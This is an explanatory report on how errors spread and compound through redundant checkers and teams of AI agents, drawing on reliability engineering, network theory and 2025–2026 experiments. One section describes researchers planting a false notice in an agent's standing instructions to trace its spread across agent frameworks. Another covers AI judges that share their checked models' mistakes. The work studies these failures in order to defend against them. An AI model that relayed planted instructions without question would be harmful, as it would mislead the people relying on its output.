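Organisations worried about missed errors often add another checker. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. Nuclear engineers were among the first to question the assumption of independence. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

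The simplest correction is the **beta-factor model**, one of three such models in a risk handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC. It assumes that a share β of each checker's misses has a common cause, so that both checkers miss those errors together. The remaining misses are independent. If q is the miss rate of each checker, then

P(both miss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 10% and β = 50%, this gives 5% + 0.25%, or 5.25%. The second checker roughly halves the misses, whereas the manager expected a tenfold cut. A third checker of the same kind lowers the figure to 5.01%, and adding more can never bring it below βq, which is 5%. Even if only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, two checkers together still miss 1.8%, nearly twice the 1% found by multiplying their miss rates.

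A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second misses 30%, but for entirely unrelated reasons, together they miss 10% × 30% = 3%. At the battery plant, a crude heat-sensitive sticker that changes colour at 85 °C would have been more useful than a second AI inspector reading the same checklist.

The beta-factor model assumes that every common cause affects all the checkers. More detailed models, such as the "multiple Greek letter" model in the same handbook, allow for causes that affect only some of them.

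For checkers who vote or whose scores somebody averages, statisticians use the **effective number of independent checks**. For k checkers whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, it is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Averaging k independent judgments divides their random variance by k, while averaging k correlated ones divides it only by n. As k grows, n approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. In the example above, where two checkers together miss 5.25% of errors, φ is (0.0525 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.47, so n is 1.36. Because the checkers don't vote and one catch is enough, another useful measure is how many independent checkers with a 10% miss rate would jointly miss 5.25%. That is ln(0.0525)/ln(0.1), or 1.28. By either measure, the second checker adds about a third of an independent checker. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models judging the same items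 and got an n of about two. At the battery plant, every check against the limit of 95 °C makes the same mistake on the same packs, so φ is 1 and n stays at 1 however many inspectors the plant adds.

The effective number of votes can mislead people who treat it as a measure of accuracy. In its experiments, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced the vote of one of seven AI judges with the result of an outside check. The panel became more accurate, although the effective number of votes didn't measurably change. All of the improvement came on items where the vote was close, because one changed vote can't overturn a clear majority. Only 199 of the panel's 569 errors in the main test were on such items. To prevent the other 370, an outside check would have needed the power to stop an item by itself. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which items the judges have accepted are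 still checked against outside evidence if the risk of a shared mistake is high.

### Finding the source from who has the error

Once packs have failed and everyone agrees that 95 °C is wrong, somebody will want to know where the figure came from. *Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2009) examines how well an investigator can find the source of a rumour without records. In the model, one node starts the rumour, and every node that has heard it passes it to each of its neighbours after a random delay. No node forgets it. The investigator arrives late and can see which nodes have the rumour and how they are connected, but not when each one heard it or from whom.

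For each node that has the rumour, their method counts the orders in which it could have spread from there to all the others that have it, then picks the node with the most. Suppose the technician at the battery plant finds 95 °C in the settings, three sets of line instructions and the inspector's checklist. The instructions and the checklist exchange values only with the settings, and nobody has recorded in which direction. If the number started in the settings, it could have reached the other four places in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If it started in the checklist, it must have gone to the settings next, and could then have reached the remaining three places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The same is true of each set of line instructions, so there are 48 possible orders in all. If they are equally likely, the settings are the best guess and will be right half the time.

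The source is harder to identify in larger networks. On a long chain, where each node has two neighbours, the middle node is only slightly more likely to be the source than the nodes near it. With 101 nodes holding the rumour, the best guess is right about 8% of the time, and the chance falls towards zero as the rumour spreads. Where every node has three neighbours and the network has no loops, the chance settles at 25%. For larger numbers of neighbours, the first paper showed only that the chance never exceeds one half. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011), by the same two researchers, gives the exact values, which rise from 25% towards a ceiling of 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, as the number of neighbours grows.

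A wrong guess is usually a node that had the rumour early. With three neighbours per node, the formula gives a 25% chance that the guess is the true source, 25% that it is the second node to have had the rumour, 19% the third and 12.5% the fourth. The guess is therefore one of the first four about four times in five. The 31% ceiling applies only to networks in which the number of reachable nodes multiplies with every step. If a network grows more slowly and evenly around the source, and the source has enough branches, the chance of finding it approaches 100%, because the rumour spreads about equally in all directions and the source stays near the centre. Networks of AI agents copying documents are probably closer to the first kind, since every recipient can pass a document to many others.

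A record of who got the error from whom removes the ceiling on the chance of finding its source. In *Rumor Source Detection under Querying with Untruthful Answers* (2017), Choi, Moon and colleagues let an investigator ask nodes "Are you the source?" and, if not, "Who told you?" With enough questions, the chance of finding the source can be as close to 100% as the investigator likes. This works even when answers to the second question are unreliable, provided they are right more often than a random pick among the node's neighbours. In a simulation on a real Facebook network, about 200 questions were enough for near certainty when more than half of those answers were true. *Information Source Finding in Networks* (2020) tested a harder case, in which only 30% of answers to "Who told you?" and 60% of answers to the first question were true. Following the answers from node to node then took about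 600 questions to reach a 90% chance of success, compared with more than 4,000 when questioning a list of nodes chosen in advance.

These results assume that repeated questions get independent answers, so that the truth emerges over many tries. A person who misremembers will probably give the same wrong name every time, and an AI agent that has lost its earlier messages may have no basis for any answer. A written log avoids both problems. With a complete log, the technician at the plant could trace a line instruction to the test report in only three lookups.

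### Recovering the original from copies of copies

Sometimes people need to know what the original said, and they have only late copies of it. Evans and colleagues studied the simplest case, an original message that is either yes or no. The first holder passes it to b others, each of those passes it to b more, and so on. At every step, the recipient gets the opposite of what the sender had with probability ε. After many generations, an investigator sees all the latest copies and tries to work out the original. As the generations pile up, the investigator can keep doing better than a coin toss only if

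b(1 − 2ε)² > 1

If each holder makes three copies, the condition holds only when the copying error is below about 21%. With ten copies, the limit is about 34%. In a single chain, each holder makes one copy (b = 1), so the condition fails for any error rate above zero. If each copy in a chain has a 1% chance of flipping the message, the tenth copy is right 91% of the time and the hundredth only 57%.

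The square arises because the signal from the original must outgrow random variation. After n generations there are bⁿ copies, and each is more likely to match the original than not, by a margin of (1 − 2ε)ⁿ. Matching copies are therefore expected to outnumber the others by [b(1 − 2ε)]ⁿ. Random variation in this difference is at least about the square root of the number of copies, or b^(n/2). The ratio of signal to variation is then [b(1 − 2ε)²]^(n/2). It grows with n if b(1 − 2ε)² exceeds 1 and vanishes if it is less, so more copies help only if they are accurate enough.

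The threshold is exact for yes-or-no messages. For messages with more possible values, such as a temperature, *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the threshold still holds if the investigator only counts how many copies give each value. In practice, software copies a number from file to file almost perfectly, while an agent that keeps summarising its own summaries may be closer to the single chain.

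Comparing several sources at each step preserves a message much better than passing on single copies. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) models a network in which each node receives several noisy inputs and passes on, for instance, the majority value. If copying errors are rare enough, the original can still be recovered even if the number of nodes per generation grows only with the logarithm of the number of generations. Without such comparisons, the number of nodes per generation has to grow exponentially. Like the earlier results on pooling signals, this holds only if the errors are independent.

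Recovering the original message requires a fuller lineage record than finding its source does. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the threshold applies even though the investigator knows exactly who copied whom. To overcome this limit, the record must also include the original message or a link to an unaltered stored version. At the battery plant, the copying was perfect, so a technician could reconstruct the engineer's entry exactly from the five matching entries. But that entry is the misreading, and the right number is one step further back, in the test report.

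## Experiments that follow an error through teams of AI agents

The formulas for spreading errors depend on how often an agent adopts a wrong claim and how often it drops one. Researchers can measure both by planting an error and looking for it in every later message. In other experiments, they record the mistakes that agents make on their own. The results differ widely. In one experiment, a false notice reached entire teams, while in another, the measured level of unsupported content fell by about a third as agents revised one another's answers.

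### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues planted one false statement in teams of three or four agents, using six popular software frameworks. A framework sets the order in which agents work and which earlier messages each one sees. The researchers wrote the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move, into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

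The notice reached every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks, and 89% of agents on average in the sixth, LangChain. All six teams included a reviewer, so having one offered little protection by itself. The team's layout mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In one-way chains, it spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central coordinator, it spread quickly to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it. In shared group chats, it reached every agent within three steps.

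This probably exaggerates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. Developers train agents to obey their standing instructions, so the notice carried more authority than a colleague's remark would have. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely got into the team's final product. The rate was near zero for almost every combination of framework and task, but 47% in one. The wrong weld limit in the invented battery plant is more like the notice, because it reached the robots and the inspector as an instruction.

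It also matters which agent has the error first. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice planted with the coordinator reached all the agents. Planted with a worker, it reached only 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, since a worker's message has to get past the coordinator before anyone else reads it. (One agent in a team of four is already 25%, so either the workers often ignored the notice themselves or the figures leave them out.)

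Xie and colleagues also varied the timing of the correction. A correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, one at the fourth step after 2.9 rounds and one at the sixth after 3.9. They call this increase "consensus inertia". But the count would rise in any team that keeps working from a wrong premise, so it measures how much work there is to redo and is poor evidence that agents resist a late correction.

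Whereas the figures above count agents or rounds, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts right answers. The researchers built teams from three Qwen language models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, and arranged them in six layouts, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The teams answered questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each question, the researchers compared a run containing a planted error to one without. They planted factual errors by making small, fluent edits that changed a name, date, relation or quantity in a text.

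When every agent that read the shared task material got the false text, average accuracy over the six layouts fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent got the false text. The shared error lowered accuracy more than the single-agent error in every combination of model and layout.

This is probably because a local error leaves the other agents with the correct text, so they can outvote or correct the one that was misled. If all the agents have the same false text, a vote only confirms it, as in any common-cause failure. A coordinator's message also goes to all its workers, which would explain the large gap Xie and colleagues found between coordinators and workers.

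The damage also depended on the layout. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when all the agents could read one another's output, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in a feedback loop. The 122-billion-parameter model was the most accurate in every layout before an error was planted, but it was not the safest. Its teams' accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was shared. Part of that drop may reflect the higher starting accuracy, which left more right answers to lose.

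### Predicting a team's response from its members

Results from testing every possible team this way would be out of date before researchers finished. Measuring each agent once and calculating what the team will do would be easier, but the adoption probability β that Xie and colleagues fitted isn't suitable for this because it changes with the layout. When they also tested a chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of a link back, β was 0.85 and the correction rate δ was 0.02. The test codeword reached 82% of the agents, fewer than in the plain chain.

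Yu and colleagues measure the agents' responses separately instead and then combine them. Their model is called REPA, for "Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents".

1. The team handles a question twice, once with a planted error and once without.
2. An AI judge compares the two versions of each agent's input and of each agent's output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.
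3. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how much of a difference gets into each agent's input, and how strongly the agent's output then changes.
4. For a new question, they measure the difference only where the error enters. They calculate the rest agent by agent, in the order in which the agents work.

For a single kind of error, the calculation for agent v is

xᵥ = mᵥ · (bᵥ · z + Σᵤ aᵥᵤ · xᵤ)

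Here z is the size of the planted difference and xᵥ is the difference in the agent's output. The factor bᵥ is the share of the planted difference that enters the agent's input directly, and aᵥᵤ is the share that arrives through a message from agent u. The factor mᵥ is the agent's own response, and the agent dampens the error if mᵥ is below 1.

Suppose a research agent passes notes to two analysts, who both write for an editor. A planted error changes the research agent's input by 0.5, and its response is 0.8, so its notes change by 0.4. The analysts take in the whole of that difference. One has a response of 0.5 and the other 0.25, so their reports change by 0.2 and 0.1. If 60% of each difference gets into the editor's input, that input changes by 0.18, and with a response of 0.9 the final answer changes by about 0.16. Replacing the more impressionable analyst with a second copy of the careful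 one would reduce this to about 0.11. (The real model uses a four-by-four table of factors for each agent's response, because a wrong fact in the input may lead to invented content in the output.)

Yu and colleagues tested whether the calculation could rank the conditions from least to most affected on questions they had not used for the estimates. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order no better than chance, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models. It was only 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that predicted the final answer directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between. Knowing who reads whom, and how each agent responds, therefore helps a good deal in finding the most vulnerable team.

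REPA helps much less in predicting the size of the effect. On the scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the average error ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49. For photosynthesis, the predicted order was good, with a correlation of 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

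The experiments have other limitations. For these predictions, the AI judge could see which error the researchers had nominally planted, and although it was told not to treat this as evidence, some of the agreement may come from that label. The score measures how much the answer's content changed, not whether a right answer became wrong. All three models belong to one family and worked in fixed layouts, whereas many real agents decide as they go whom to consult.

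### The figure of 17.2

A planted error has already got past its author, so to measure the harm teams do with the errors they make themselves, researchers have to let teams work without interference and compare them with a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, revised 2026), the source of the claim that agents amplify errors 17.2 times without central checking and 4.4 times with it.

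They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and work on the command line. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together
- agents under a coordinator that checked their work
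- agents that debated with one another
- agents with a coordinator who could also talk among themselves

Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same for all of them.

On Kim and colleagues' measure of "trace-level" error amplification, independent agents scored 17.2, debating teams 7.8, the mixed type 5.1 and agents under a coordinator 4.4, with the single agent set at 1. They estimated these scores from the tokens in execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. They define the measure as the extra computational work that arises when coordination between agents fails. A score of 17.2 therefore does not mean that a team produced 17 wrong answers for every wrong answer from a single agent.

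The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is hard to interpret. It can't reflect mistakes passing from agent to agent, because these agents never exchanged messages. Kim and colleagues also recorded no coordination failures in these teams when they sorted the observed errors by type.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues give a second measure, the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and independent agents failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. Teams under a coordinator failed 53.7%, or 1.01 times as many as the single agent, and debating teams failed slightly fewer than the single agent. In a regression that also accounted for costs, team size and task difficulty, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The researchers conclude that efficiency and overhead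 explain the differences better.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents failed 83% of the tasks and a single agent failed 43%, a ratio of 1.9. In financial analysis, where several agents can study different documents at the same time, a team with a coordinator failed 37% and a single agent failed 65%, a ratio of 0.57. These ratios measure other effects of teamwork as well as the spread of errors. With a fixed budget, each member of a team can think for less time than an agent working alone, and messages use up part of each member's share. In the planning task, some teams spent their effort looking up recipes and checking inventories that every agent could already see.

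The study does support using a coordinator that compares answers. Forgetting something already established accounted for 15.8% to 25.2% of errors with single agents, but 8.3% under a coordinator. Numbers that drifted through rounding and unit conversions were harder to catch, and their share of errors fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. This is discouraging for factories, where many instructions are numbers.

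### Revising with and without the original

Unlike independent agents, agents in a chain build on one another's work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that mistakes decreased along such chains. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on questions about ten subjects, from the Roman Empire to blockchain. The first agent answered the question, and each later agent received the question and all earlier answers and wrote a new version.

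To score an answer, the researchers broke it into single factual claims. They compared each claim with reference facts, added the verdict of an AI judge and averaged the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35.

This result is weaker because it appears that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment, 0.4176, is exactly the average for the first agents in the chains, and LLaMA's average, 0.2724, is exactly the score of the third agents. GPT-5.3 had the worst score of the three models and LLaMA the best, so the fall along the chain may partly or even mostly reflect the change of model. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the score also fell in a comparison run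 where one model revised its own answer, from 0.418 for a single attempt to 0.371.

Some of the improvement also came from the agents saying less. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims, worsened 7.3%, and deleted or "overcorrected" another 15.2%. Overcorrecting includes turning a true claim into an unsupported one. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three agents, from 78.9% to 76.9%, which the hallucination score alone does not show.

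Every agent in these chains could go back to the original question, and the subjects were at least partly covered by the models' training. In much office work, people pass on only the latest version of a file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this situation with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents and tasks from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

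Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which someone would have to write for every edit. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with an instruction to undo it. A model might first split a charity's accounts into one file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, this round trip returns the original accounts. Ten round trips consist of 20 edits, and the model does each one in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

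For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the meaning of the final document with that of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
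| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three models, the best of the 19, lost an average of 25% of the content in 20 edits. The average loss for all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues found that models generally do better on programming files and other highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

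Scores fell slowly and steadily on average, but in single runs a model would return the document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. With GPT-5.4, 55% of runs had at least one drop of 10 points or more, and such drops accounted for 81% of the model's total loss. Someone who checked one or two edits would therefore probably see good work and conclude that the rest was fine.

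Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. The best models' damage is therefore harder to notice, because a changed figure is harder to spot than a missing page.

Short tests also predicted the results of long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi to 64%. Longer documents lost a larger share of their content. After 20 edits by GPT-5.4, files of about 1,000 tokens kept 91% of their content, while files of about 10,000 tokens kept 60%.

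The losses slow over time, though. If GPT-5.4 had lost 5.7% of the remaining content in every round trip, it would have kept 56% after ten, but it actually kept 71.5%. In an extended test, it still had 59% after 100 edits. Perhaps the content that is hardest to preserve is lost first.

The test leaves out some protections that exist in practice. Nobody reviewed the edits, and the models could not look at the original, which a careful office would keep. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code. The results were slightly worse with these tools, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. However, the researchers describe their set-up as basic, and a better one might help.

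The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and progress has been fast. The tested version of GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, lost 85.3% of the content. The best models of late 2026 would probably lose less than 25%. But GPT-5.4 still lost more than a quarter despite being a large improvement, so the problem may well remain.

### Why the measured sizes differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a team of four agents normally answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Somebody plants a false statement in one agent, and all four adopt it every time. The statement matters for only some of the questions, so the team still gets 40 right. The number of agents holding the error has grown fourfold, but the number of wrong answers has risen from 50 to 60, a factor of 1.2.

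Each measure also has a maximum that depends on its starting value. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks. A team can't fail more than 100%, so its failure rate could be at most 1.9 times as high on average. The figure of 17.2 therefore can't be a ratio of failed tasks. The factors below come from each study's results.

| Experiment | What is counted | Starting value | Highest possible factor | Observed factor |
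|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, teams of four | Agents with the error | 1 of 4 | 4 | 3.6 to 4 |
| Yu and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter model, shared error, all agents connected | Wrong answers | 62% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, independent agents | Failed tasks | 53.4% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4, from 2 to 20 edits | Content lost | 5.7% | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues, chains of three | Hallucination score | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.64 |

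The factors of 1.5 for wrong answers and 4 for agents are each close to the highest value possible. Failures can multiply far more in an organisation whose agents rarely fail. If its normal failure rate is 1%, an error in the shared input that makes 30% of the results wrong multiplies failures by 30. Low ratios from difficult benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that errors won't grow much in routine work, where nearly everything normally goes right.

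Planting an error shows how much damage a plausible mistake does once it is in the system. An average over natural errors also depends on how often such mistakes occur, and it includes many that the next agent easily spots. Suppose that one task in 50 has a false statement in its shared input, and that this lowers accuracy on those tasks by 20 points. Average accuracy over all tasks then falls by only 0.4 points, which few benchmarks could detect. People need the average to decide whether to use a team of agents, but to judge the risk of a rare disaster they need to know what happens in the one task in 50.

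The remaining difference is whether the team still has access to correct information. Errors did little damage or shrank when the other agents had it, as when Yu and colleagues misled only one agent, or when the question itself contained it, as in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues. Errors did much more damage when every agent read the same false text, and they built up when each session received only the latest version of a document. The contrast between the chains and the documents is only suggestive, because those experiments also used different models, tasks and scores. The evidence from Yu and colleagues is firmer, because they changed only how many agents received the error and kept the models, the layouts and the type of error the same.

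## Experiments on whether people and AI checkers catch an error

Most organisations have a person review what their AI agents propose, or a second AI model grade it. How much this helps depends on how often the checker catches an error, and on whether it tends to miss the same errors the agent makes. Researchers have measured both, for doctors who receive wrong advice from a machine and for AI models that judge one another.

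### Doctors who received wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The manager of the invented battery plant made an error of omission by failing to act because the AI inspector raised no alarm. Most experiments test errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

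Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a supposedly new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

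*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* repeated the test with a language model in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which version each physician had received then scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

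That average includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with wrong advice. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. The course did not fully protect them from errors in ChatGPT's advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

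People would soon stop using a system that was wrong half the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the natural mistakes of a more accurate assistant, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited source supported them, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

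CORA's citations also seem to have made some of its errors more convincing, although lineage is supposed to help people find errors. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those already inclined to believe CORA may have been more likely to see support. Still, a link to a source seems to offer little protection when the reader misjudges what the source supports.

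Advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 assessments include all the cases in which the AI was right. The rate would be higher if it were counted only over cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, as in the study of CORA. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

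Wrong advice can mislead people whether or not they think it came from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

### Doctors who could see the results

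Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people notice that advice is wrong when they can see how things turn out. The study used 105 doctors, an invented disease and an invented drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients in turn. An AI system had supposedly classed 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it under either label.

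The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both groups. They gave 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The doctors' own decisions had helped to make the label look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so the average doctor would have seen about 19 of those 30 patients recover, compared with 14 of the other 30. To discover that the label was meaningless, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average doctor left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

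In a second experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked 118 doctors to rate a drug that had no effect. Among both the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and the others, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The doctors rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert, so they don't show that AI advice is harder to unlearn than other advice. The task was also artificial. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors probably assumed somebody had already validated the system, and that physicians with research training might do better. But the mechanism could easily occur elsewhere. At the battery plant, every line welds to the wrong limit, 95 °C, so when packs start to fail, the plant has no recent packs welded to the right limit to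 compare them with.

### How a slight human bias comes back larger

In all of these experiments the machine was wrong from the start, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined a mistake that began with people.

Researchers showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers. A new group of 50 people then judged more sets. After each answer, they saw the network's response and could change their own. For comparison, the researchers ran the same sequence with people in place of the network. The table shows the share of "more sad" answers, which would be 50% without bias.

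| Stage | Loop through an AI system | Loop through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
| New group, before contact | 50% | 51% |
| New group, during contact | 56% | 51% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before they saw the other response to that set of faces. In the AI loop, the share rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so people had begun to see more sadness themselves and were not just copying. Measured as the distance from 50%, a bias of 3 points grew to 15 in the network and 11 in the new group. In the human loop, the bias didn't grow.

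The network enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If labels were random except that 53% of them were "sad", a program that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of them, while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Training rewards matches, so it favours always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two further networks. The one trained on random labels with a 3-point bias classified every set as sad, while the one trained on otherwise accurate labels with the same bias kept a bias of exactly 3 points. Noisy human judgements are therefore riskier training material than consistent ones, even if both contain the same bias.

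People also changed their answer more often when they disagreed with the network (33% of disagreements) than when they disagreed with a person (11%). The rate was 32% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI system's, and 17% when they presented the network's answers as a person's. The label affected these immediate changes more than the content did. Both the label and the content contributed to the slower change in people's own judgement.

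In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that always overestimated raised their estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. Relative to the starting values, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer may therefore say that a machine hasn't changed their standards without realizing that it has.

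Glickman and Sharot followed the bias around the loop only once. They didn't train a second network on the new group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias would keep growing. The network was also much simpler than a language model, and participants saw twelve faces for only half a second, which left them very open to suggestion. An engineer reading a legible test report would probably be harder to sway.

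### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI model can check work without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if wrong answers were random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

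In the first dataset, choosing models from different companies lowered agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. In the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Some of this effect may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models that both gave the right answer to a wrongly keyed question would count as sharing an error. But if the pattern is real, checkers will become less independent as models improve.

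This overlap distorts the grades that AI judges give. In an invented example, a judge has no answer key and marks an answer as right whenever it matches the judge's own. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, of which the judge gets 55 right and 5 wrong.

1. The judge correctly credits the 55 answers they both get right.
2. It marks the 5 other right answers as wrong, because it disagrees with them.
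3. Both models are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge credits 9 of these errors.

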